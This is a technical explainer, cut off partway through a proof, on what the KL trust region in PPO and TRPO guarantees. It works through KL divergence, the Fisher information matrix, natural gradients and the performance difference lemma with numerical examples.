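# What the KL trust region in PPO guarantees and what it does not

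## What does PPO limit when it updates a policy?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, a reward signal scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. PPO does this in many small updates, and is called "proximal" because each update is meant to leave the system close to where it was before. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. PPO and its relatives are now standard tools for training language models, both on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

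The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a new policy is from the old one. The trust region is the set of new policies within a chosen KL divergence of the old one.

### States, actions and advantages

At each step the system is in a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$. For a language model, the state is the text so far (the prompt plus what the model has written) and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$.

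A *trajectory* is a run from the first state to the last. For a language model, this is one prompt and one complete response. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step $t$, by a policy term and an environment term. The policy term $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken, and the environment term is the probability of the state that follows. Training changes only the policy terms. When a model only writes text, the environment term is 1, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. When the model calls tools or browses the web, the environment term includes the probability of what the tool or website returns.

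The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Classical reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that in RLHF the reward normally applies to the response as a whole, and implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. PPO implementations compute the objective for each token, so treating each token as an action fits PPO better than treating the entire response as a single action, as many accounts of RLHF do.

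PPO updates a policy using the *advantages* of actions. The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the model takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Suppose a model is halfway through a calculation, gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and succeeds 40% of the time from this point. A next token that raises the success rate to 55% has an advantage of 0.15, and one that lowers it to 10% has an advantage of −0.30. Training raises the probability of the first token and lowers the probability of the second. PPO estimates the advantages because their exact values are unknown.

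### Why one oversized update is costly

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often in many parallel copies, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action in the resulting batch. An optimiser then makes several passes over that batch, changing the parameters as it goes. The updated policy then collects the next batch. The policy that generated the current batch is called the *old policy*, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

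Several passes over one batch make better use of expensive data, but they create a mismatch. After the first change of parameters, the data no longer come from the policy in training. PPO corrects for this with the *probability ratio*

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\text{probability of } a_t \text{ in state } s_t \text{ under the new policy}}{\text{probability of } a_t \text{ in state } s_t \text{ under the old policy}},$$

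so that an action the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The average of ratio times advantage over the batch is the *surrogate objective*, an estimate of improvement that needs no fresh data. The correction is incomplete. It reweights the actions, but a new policy also ends up in different states, and the batch contains only the states that the old policy visited. Close to the old policy this hardly matters. Further away, the surrogate can go on rising while the true return falls.

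Nothing in the surrogate makes an optimiser stop at that point. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps of training per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. It was 0.82 with PPO's clipping rule at its best setting and 0.74 with a KL penalty that adjusts its strength during training. The average without a limit is negative because of a single task, a running robot called half cheetah, so it shows how badly training can fail, but not that it failed on every task.

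The damage from a bad update lasts in reinforcement learning because the worse policy generates the next batch of data. In ordinary supervised learning, a bad step leaves the dataset unchanged, so the next step can undo it. But if an update makes a language model end every answer at the first token, the next batch contains only one-token answers. If they all earn the same low reward, their advantages are close to zero, and the data contain almost no information about how to recover.

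### Measuring the distance between two policies

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of actions, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken over the first distribution. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$ grows large when the new policy almost never takes actions that the old one used. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$ grows large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one almost never took. Many papers call one order "forward" and the other "reverse", but those names depend on which distribution the writer regards as the target, so it is safer to state the order explicitly.

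*Total variation distance* is easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

It equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it is the same in both directions.

Take a state with two possible actions. The old policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After an update the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Then

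- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037$ nats;
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$ nats;
- the total variation distance is 0.1;
- the probability ratios are about 0.89 for A and exactly 2 for B.

The two KL values are fairly close, and they get closer as the step shrinks. If B's probability rises only to 0.11, they are about 0.00052 and 0.00054. For large changes they can differ greatly. If the update reduces B's probability to zero, the total variation distance is again 0.1 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$ is only 0.105, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$ is infinite, because the old policy gives B positive probability and the new one gives it none.

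*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

If the KL divergence in some state is 0.02 nats, the probability of any event in that state can change by at most 0.1. This is the basic way to turn a statement about KL into a statement about behaviour. However, a small total variation distance does not imply a small KL, as the dropped action shows.

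A language model makes hundreds or thousands of choices per response, so it matters whether a KL figure refers to one token or to the whole text. The *chain rule* relates them. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from the first policy gives

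$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token KLs. The same holds for an agent with tools, because both policies face the same environment and its terms cancel. For responses of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 nats per token amounts to 1 nat per response, so the KL of the same update can be accurately reported as 0.001 or 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any event to about 0.02 for a single token with the average KL, and to about 0.71 for the whole response.

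Computing the whole-response KL exactly would require a sum over every possible response, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties in language-model training, describes as intractable. Training code instead samples responses and averages the log-ratios, so the KL on a training dashboard is a noisy estimate.

### From the natural gradient to GRPO

Limiting policy updates by KL is older than PPO. Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient (2001) chose the direction of each update by its effect on the policy's probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the KL caused by a small parameter change. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) made the KL an explicit limit on every update. In 2017, PPO replaced TRPO's constrained optimisation with a clipped objective that ordinary gradient methods can optimise. Group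 relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adapts PPO to language models. It drops the separate network that predicts returns and scores each response against others to the same prompt. Later variants mostly change how the probability ratio is computed or clipped. GSPO computes one ratio per response instead of one per token, and CISPO uses the clipped ratio as a weight on each token's gradient, so every token still contributes.

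### Three quantities that people call "the KL"

A single language-model run can involve three different limits, and researchers often discuss them under one name.

| Quantity | What it compares | Usual order | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-update KL | Old policy and new policy, after one round of optimisation | Old to new | A hard limit in TRPO; in PPO often just a logged number |
| Reference KL | Current policy and a fixed earlier model | New to reference | A penalty on the reward or in the loss |
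| Clipped ratio | Old policy and new policy, on sampled actions only | None, since it is not a divergence | Removes the incentive to move a ratio further out |

TRPO averages the KL of each update over the states that the old policy visited and keeps the average below a threshold $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues set $\delta = 0.01$ in all their robot-locomotion experiments, so the two-action update above, at 0.037 nats, would exceed the limit if every state changed that much. The KL is usually measured from the old policy to the new one, but some methods reverse the order. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which extends trust-region methods to problems with explicit constraints on behaviour, measures it from new to old. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same, and argues that TRPO's theoretical guarantee still holds because Pinsker's inequality bounds the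 total variation distance between the policies with the KL in either order.

The reference KL answers a different need. A language model enters reinforcement learning with a great deal already in place, such as fluency and the habit of following instructions, and its developers want to keep it. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, draw the contrast plainly: classical PPO stays near the previous version of the policy, while RLHF almost always anchors to the initial model, the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The standard objective is

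$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. In this order the penalty falls on responses that the new policy favours and the reference model finds improbable. The direction may matter less than the definitions suggest while the policy stays near its starting point. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that penalties in either direction gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL in runs with 8-billion-parameter models. The paper's explanation is a conjecture, that the two divergences nearly coincide when both are low, and it expects them to differ in long runs that move far from the reference.

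The old policy is updated with every batch, while the reference model stays fixed, so a run can keep every per-update KL tiny and still end far from the reference. The terminology makes the two easy to confuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the reference penalty a "trust-region penalty", and Lambert warns readers of his PPO code that the stored "old" probabilities do not come from the reference model.

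PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive to push the probability ratios of actions in the batch further outside an interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2. It contains no KL term. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping in the usual way, as an approximation to a trust-region constraint that avoids TRPO's computational overhead. In the two-action example, a single update with one KL gives A a ratio of 0.89, inside the interval, and B a ratio of 2, far outside it.

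The training settings determine which of these limits operate. The ratio equals 1 when optimisation on a batch begins, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. Lambert notes that language-model developers often take only one step per batch, in which case clipping never applies and the reference penalty provides most of the restraint. He adds that many developers of reasoning models have switched the reference penalty off. A run with one step per batch and no reference penalty would still be called PPO or GRPO, but only the learning rate and similar optimiser settings would limit its updates.

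Even where a KL limit holds, it restricts only how much the action probabilities change and does not account for what the actions do. In the two-action example, the divergence from the old policy to the new one would be 0.037 nats whether B were a harmless synonym for A or a command that wipes a disk. This leaves open how much a KL limit restricts the policy's behavior.

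## Why does the Fisher information matrix measure the size of an update?

An optimiser changes a network's parameters, but a KL limit applies to the probabilities the network produces. To respect the limit, an algorithm has to predict how much a change in the parameters will change the policy. For small changes, it can do this with the Fisher information matrix, which TRPO uses to choose both the direction and the length of each step.

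### Parameter distance and policy distance

The obvious way to keep an update small is to limit the distance between the old parameters and the new ones. van Heeswijk (2022), in *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained*, gives a counterexample. A policy draws its action from a normal distribution, and its two parameters are the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$. An update moves the mean from 0 to 1 and leaves $\sigma$ alone, so the parameter distance is 1 whatever $\sigma$ is. With $\sigma = 0.3$ the old and new distributions barely overlap. With $\sigma = 3$ they almost coincide. The KL between two normal distributions with equal spread is $(\Delta\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, which comes to 5.56 nats for the narrow pair and 0.056 for the wide one. (The lecture note itself prints 0.82 and 0.023, which do not follow from the formula.)

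In a language model, too, the same change in the network's output can change the probabilities by very different amounts. The network outputs a number for each possible token, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two actions, A and B, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of B. Raising $z$ by 1 increases $p$ from 0.5 to 0.73, but if $p$ starts at 0.0001, it increases only to 0.00027.

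Parameters can also change a lot without changing the policy. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the policy exactly the same.

In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2002) criticizes ordinary gradient ascent for having inconsistent units. The method changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the return with respect to that parameter. If the parameter is in metres, the change should be in metres too, but the slope is in reward per metre. The size of the step therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

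### From the KL to the Fisher matrix

Take a single state $s$ and a parameter change $\Delta\theta$. The *score vector* of an action, $u(a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ at the old parameters, gives the rate at which the log-probability of $a$ changes with each parameter. A Taylor expansion to second order gives the new log-probability:

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \approx \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + u(a)^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top H(a)\, \Delta\theta,$$

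where $H(a)$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The KL from old to new is the average of $\log \pi_{\text{old}} - \log \pi_{\text{new}}$ over actions from the old policy, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)]^\top \Delta\theta - \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H(a)]\, \Delta\theta.$$

There is no constant term, because the KL between a policy and itself is zero. The linear term vanishes too, because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are:

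$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The KL is never negative and equals zero at $\Delta\theta = 0$, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero.

That leaves the quadratic term. Differentiating $\log \pi$ twice gives

$$H(a) = \frac{\nabla^2 \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - u(a)\,u(a)^\top.$$

The average of $\nabla^2\pi/\pi$ is $\nabla^2 \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla^2 1 = 0$, by the same argument. So $-\mathbb{E}[H(a)] = \mathbb{E}[u(a)u(a)^\top]$, the expected outer product of the score vector with itself. Averaging over the states that the old policy visits gives the Fisher information matrix,

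$$F = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[u(s,a)\, u(s,a)^\top\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta.$$

To first order, $u^\top\Delta\theta$ is the change in an action's log-probability, so $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$ is the mean square of those changes. For a small update, the KL is about half that mean square. If log-probabilities typically move by 0.1, the KL is about 0.005 nats. The KL from the new policy to the old has the same quadratic term, so the two directions are approximately equal for small steps.

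For two actions and the single parameter $z$, the score is $1-p$ for B and $-p$ for A, so $F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. $F$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. The same logit change therefore produces about 25 times as much KL in a state where the two actions are equally likely as in one where B has probability 0.01.

### The natural gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate objective at the old parameters. For a small step the surrogate rises by about $g^\top \Delta\theta$. The problem is then to maximise $g^\top \Delta\theta$ subject to $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta \le \delta$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the derivative of

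$$g^\top \Delta\theta - \lambda\left(\tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta - \delta\right)$$

is zero when $g = \lambda F \Delta\theta$, which gives $\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} F^{-1} g$. The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the *natural gradient*. A linear objective keeps rising along it, so the best step uses up the whole limit. Putting $\Delta\theta$ back into the constraint gives $g^\top F^{-1} g / 2\lambda^2 = \delta$, and so

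$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

If we limit parameter distance instead, the identity matrix replaces $F$, and the same calculation gives ordinary gradient ascent.

A small example shows how the two directions differ. A policy visits two states equally often and has a separate logit for each. The probability $p$ of choosing action B is 0.5 in state 1 and 0.01 in state 2, and B's advantage is 1 unit higher than A's in both. The gradient for each logit is the visiting frequency times $p(1-p)$ times the advantage gap, which gives 0.125 for state 1 and 0.00495 for state 2. The diagonal entries of $F$ are the visiting frequency times $p(1-p)$, which gives the same two numbers because the advantage gap is 1. So $F^{-1}g = (1, 1)$, because the visiting frequency and $p(1-p)$ cancel, leaving only the advantage gap.

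With $\delta = 0.01$, the natural step raises both logits by 0.39. The probability of B goes from 0.50 to 0.60 in state 1 and from 0.010 to 0.015 in state 2, and the true average KL is 0.0100, as predicted. An ordinary gradient step with the same KL raises the logits by 0.40 in state 1 and 0.016 in state 2, so state 2 hardly changes. The immediate gain in the surrogate is about 0.051 for the natural step and 0.050 for the ordinary one. Although this difference is small, the natural gradient keeps improving the policy for rare actions and in rarely visited states, where the ordinary gradient changes it very little.

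### What Amari, Kakade, and Bagnell and Schneider added

In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, Amari (1998) introduced the natural gradient as the direction of steepest change when the parameter space has its own geometry, and derived it for perceptrons and two signal-separation problems. Amari also proved that learning from one example at a time with natural gradients is eventually as accurate as the best estimate from all the data at once. He suggested that it might also shorten the plateaus where ordinary training stalls.

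Kakade brought the idea to reinforcement learning by averaging each state's Fisher matrix over the states the policy visits. One of the paper's tests has two states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for staying in the first and 2 for staying in the second. The agent initially spends most of its time in the first state, and the ordinary gradient scales learning in each state by how often the policy visits it. Training with that gradient therefore reinforced staying in the first state, and the share of time spent in the second fell from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$ before the policy recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner, although the ordinary gradient gained reward faster at the start. The example favors the natural gradient and uses exact gradients, so such a large speedup should not be expected in practice. In Tetris, with gradients estimated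 from samples, the natural gradient also improved far faster than the ordinary one.

By Kakade's theorem, a natural-gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ by $1 + \alpha f(s,a)$ to first order, where $f(s,a)$ is the best estimate of the action's advantage that is linear in the score vector. The pattern in the two-logit example is the special case in which this estimate is exact.

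One question remained: why average over states in this particular way? Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, started from the probability distribution over whole paths and derived the metric from that. The link takes only a few lines. The environment's terms in a trajectory's probability do not depend on $\theta$, so the score vector of the trajectory is the sum of the score vectors of its actions. In the outer product of that sum, the cross terms between different steps average to zero, because each action's score has mean zero given everything that came before. For trajectories of $T$ steps,

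$$F_{\text{trajectory}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[u_t u_t^\top\big] = T\,F.$$

The matrix $F$ measures how much an update changes the distribution of whole responses, divided by response length. This follows from the second-order version of the chain rule for the KL.

It may also explain a discrepancy in Kakade's paper. Kakade rescaled the parameters of a simple control problem by a factor of 10. Natural-gradient training was about a thousand times faster than ordinary training, but its learning curves still differed slightly between scalings. Kakade attributed the difference to the weighting by state frequencies, but those depend only on the policy, so rescaling the parameters doesn't change them. A more likely cause is the small multiple of the identity matrix that Kakade added to $F$ in every simulation, because its effect does depend on the scaling.

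*Part IV* (2021), a chapter of an online tutorial on the geometry of optimisation, points out that the natural gradient is unaffected by any smooth change of coordinates, but a step of finite length is unaffected only by linear ones. For example, a natural-gradient step in logits and one in probabilities start in the same direction but end at different policies.

$F$ also does not describe the curvature of the return. In Amari's estimation problems, the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian of the loss near the solution, and the efficiency result depends on this convergence. Kakade notes that it fails for policies, because the Hessian of the return includes the values of actions and how those values change, while $F$ includes neither.

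A recent theorem describes where many natural-gradient steps lead. Müller, in *Natural policy gradient methods*, presents it as joint work with Semih Çaycı from 2026. In the ideal case of exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the policy after training time $t$ is the one that maximises

$$\text{return} - \frac{1}{t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{start}).$$

Training with no explicit penalty thus follows the same path as training with a gradually weakening KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With enough training, the policy becomes optimal for whatever reward it receives.

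### How TRPO computes the step

For a network with $d$ parameters, $F$ has $d^2$ entries. The Atari policies in the TRPO paper had 33,500 parameters, so $F$ had about 1.1 billion entries. Inverting $F$ takes on the order of $d^3$ operations (Wu, 2024, *Advanced policy space methods*), which makes direct inversion infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

TRPO never builds the full matrix $F$. It needs only the product of $F$ with a vector $v$, which it can compute for each state in three steps. It first finds how the network's outputs would change if the parameters moved along $v$. It then multiplies that change by the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which is small and has a simple formula. Finally, it backpropagates the result to the parameters. Averaging over states gives the *Fisher-vector product*, which takes about as much computation as one gradient.

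The conjugate gradient method then solves $Fx = g$ using only such products. Each product improves its estimate of $x$, and stopping early gives an approximate answer. Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 iterations and found that more iterations did not speed up learning. On the full batch, ten products per update would have taken over 90% of the computation, so they estimated $F$ from a tenth of the batch. The products then took about as much computation as the gradient.

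Implementations usually apply *damping* as well, replacing $F$ with $F + cI$ for a small constant $c$. This keeps the equation solvable when some directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the policy.

The approximate solution $x$ sets the direction of the step, and $\beta = \sqrt{2\delta / x^\top F x}$ sets its length. Both rest on Taylor expansions, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the resulting step may therefore exceed the limit on the actual KL or fail to improve the surrogate. To prevent this, TRPO ends with a *backtracking line search*. It starts with the full step, measures the actual KL and surrogate on the batch, and shrinks the step by a constant factor until the KL is within $\delta$ and the surrogate has risen. If no step meets both conditions, TRPO keeps the old policy. Schulman and colleagues report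 that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy.

The experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" suggest that controlling the step length matters at least as much as the direction. The paper compares TRPO with Kakade's natural gradient, which uses a fixed step coefficient and has no KL check. With the best coefficient from a search in factors of three, natural gradient did well on balancing a pole and swimming but never learned to hop or walk forward. TRPO learned all four tasks.

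Schulman and colleagues describe the whole procedure as taking only slightly more computation than a gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) argues that TRPO remains computationally demanding even with conjugate gradients, because every iteration needs a Fisher-vector product and the line search adds further evaluations of the policy. The lower estimate depends on using a tenth of the data for $F$, and even then every TRPO update requires the extra computation.

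### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Suppose an update raises the probability of an action from 0.01 to 0.05. With the logit as the parameter, the change is 1.65 and the Fisher information $F$ is 0.0099, so the quadratic form gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.0099 \times 1.65^2 \approx 0.0135$ nats. The true KL from the old policy to the new one is almost twice that. With the probability itself as the parameter, $F = 1/(p(1-p)) \approx 101$, and the quadratic form overestimates the KL.

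| Measure of the change from 0.01 to 0.05 | Nats |
|---|---|
| Quadratic form in the logit | 0.0135 |
| True KL, old to new | 0.0247 |
| True KL, new to old | 0.0413 |
| Quadratic form in the probability | 0.0808 |

The logit version is too low because the quadratic form uses the starting value of $p(1-p)$ throughout, while the actual value grows from 0.0099 to 0.0475 during the update. For the reverse update, from 0.05 down to 0.01, the quadratic form gives 0.065 nats and the true KL is 0.041. In logits, the approximation therefore overstates the KL when a fairly rare action becomes rarer and understates it when a rare action becomes more common, which is the worrying error for anyone who relies on the limit for safety.

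TRPO uses a line search to catch such errors. With $\delta = 0.01$, the quadratic form would allow a logit change of 1.42, which raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.040. The true KL would be 0.0167, which exceeds $\delta$, so TRPO would reject the step. If it then halved the logit change, the probability would rise to 0.020 with a KL of 0.0032, and TRPO would accept the step if the surrogate had improved.

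The quadratic approximation to the KL becomes extremely inaccurate when a policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose the probability of B is one in a million. Then $F \approx 10^{-6}$, and a logit change of 141 has an approximate KL of only 0.01 nats. That change would make B practically certain, and its true KL is about 128 nats. Language models are nearly deterministic at many tokens, for instance in the middle of a long word, where one continuation has nearly all the probability.

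Sampling noise makes the problem worse. Without it, the gradient for B is as small as $F$, and the two cancel. But in a batch of 50,000 steps from such states, B will usually not occur. If it occurs once, the estimated gradient is about 20 times its true value, and dividing by the tiny $F$ makes the step about 20 times too large as well. Kakade encountered a version of this problem when the policies drifted towards determinism during training and $F$ approached a singular matrix. Adding about $10^{-3}$ times the identity kept it invertible. Thomas treats the general case in *GeNGA*, noting that a Fisher matrix is guaranteed only to have no negative directions, and that the standard natural gradient does not apply when some directions are exactly zero. Softmax outputs always have such a direction, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

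Damping restores a limit on parameter distance. With $c = 10^{-3}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the largest permitted logit change for the one-in-a-million action falls from 141 to about 4.5. That is much safer, but the bound now comes almost entirely from $c$ and depends on the units of the parameters, an arbitrariness the Fisher matrix was meant to remove. Kakade found that controlling the damping term more carefully gave faster learning and higher final scores in Tetris.

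### The true and the "empirical" Fisher matrix

The definition of $F$ averages over actions sampled from the policy itself. Much machine-learning code instead averages over the labels in a dataset and calls the result the *empirical Fisher*. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that this name is misleading, because dataset labels are not samples from the model and the matrix is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix. The paper shows on simple linear regression that using the empirical Fisher can distort the direction of the update and do worse than plain gradient descent. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also finds the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a measure of curvature, although it keeps the approximate independence from parametrisation.

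The two-action state shows how much the two matrices can differ. If the model gives B a probability of 0.01, the true value of $F$ is 0.0099. If the dataset's label is always B, the empirical value is $(1-0.01)^2 \approx 0.98$, about 99 times too large. If the label is always A, it is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, about 99 times too small. The empirical matrix approaches the true one only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Anyone who measures a language model's Fisher matrix on a fixed set of prompts and answers, including safety prompts, therefore needs to know whether the model generated the answers.

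Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem because the actions in a fresh batch are sampled from the old policy. Schulman and colleagues tested a version of TRPO called "empirical FIM", which averages outer products of score vectors over the sampled actions. In Kunstner and colleagues' terms, this is a sampled estimate of the true Fisher matrix. It is noisier than TRPO's usual method, which computes the average over all possible actions in each state exactly, but the policies improved at a similar rate with both methods.

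The empirical Fisher also appears in explanations of Adam, the optimiser that most PPO implementations use. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and Kingma and Ba described that average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that such methods succeed instead by adapting to noise in the gradient. The resemblance to the Fisher is even weaker in PPO, because the gradients that Adam squares are averages over many actions, each weighted by its advantage, and so depend on the rewards as well as the policy. Adam also differs from the natural gradient by taking a square root and ignoring all interactions between parameters.

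PPO does not explicitly use the Fisher information matrix. Wu presents it as a deliberate way to avoid the natural gradient, which takes a lot of computation even with TRPO's shortcuts. The clipped version takes several passes of first-order steps and uses a clipping rule in place of Fisher-vector products, a step length derived from $\delta$, and a line search that could reject an update.

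## What does the trust-region theorem promise?

The trust-region theorem, which Schulman and colleagues proved in the TRPO paper, limits how far the true return can fall below the surrogate objective's estimate. Language-model researchers still build on it. For example, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) cites it as a formal guarantee of steady improvement. The guarantee holds only under much stricter conditions than practical updates meet.

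### The performance difference lemma

The theorem starts from an exact identity. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy. For any two policies,

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The new policy's expected return minus the old one's equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages, measured under the old policy, of the actions the new policy takes. Most papers credit this *performance difference lemma* to Kakade and John Langford, who used it in 2002. Wu also lists a 1997 version by Burnetas and Katehakis.

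The proof uses a telescoping sum. On average, $A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V$ is the old policy's value function. In the discounted sum over the new policy's trajectory, every $V$ after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus $V(s_0)$, and the average of $V(s_0)$ is the old policy's return.

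If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall, however far the policy has moved. Classical policy iteration meets this condition by picking the best action in every state. A neural network trained on estimated advantages will usually have a negative average advantage in some states, and the change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits them.

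The batch contains only the old policy's states, so the surrogate averages over those instead:

$$L(\text{new}) = J(\text{old}) + \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{old}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar A(s_t)\Big], \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

The second term is the surrogate gain. At the old policy, $L$ and $J$ have the same value and the same slope, so a sufficiently small step that raises $L$ also raises $J$. The slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

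A toy task shows how the surrogate gain can differ from the true gain. A response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and earns a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one B. The old policy picks B with probability 0.1 at each step and succeeds 18% of the time. If an update raises that probability by $d$ at both steps, the surrogate gain is $1.6d$ and the true gain is $1.6d - 2d^2$. With $d = 0.1$, they are 0.16 and 0.14. With $d = 0.85$, the surrogate gain is 1.36, more than the maximum reward, while the success rate drops to 9.5%. The surrogate is wrong because it scores a B at the second step as if the first token were still A 90% of the time.

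### The bound and its proof

In the toy task the gain grows with $d$ and the error with $d^2$. Kakade and Langford proved a bound with this property for one special kind of update, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and a different policy with probability $\alpha$. Such mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because each update adds another network to keep. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies:

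$$J(\text{new}) \ge L(\text{new}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

The main proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" runs both policies on the same random numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state.

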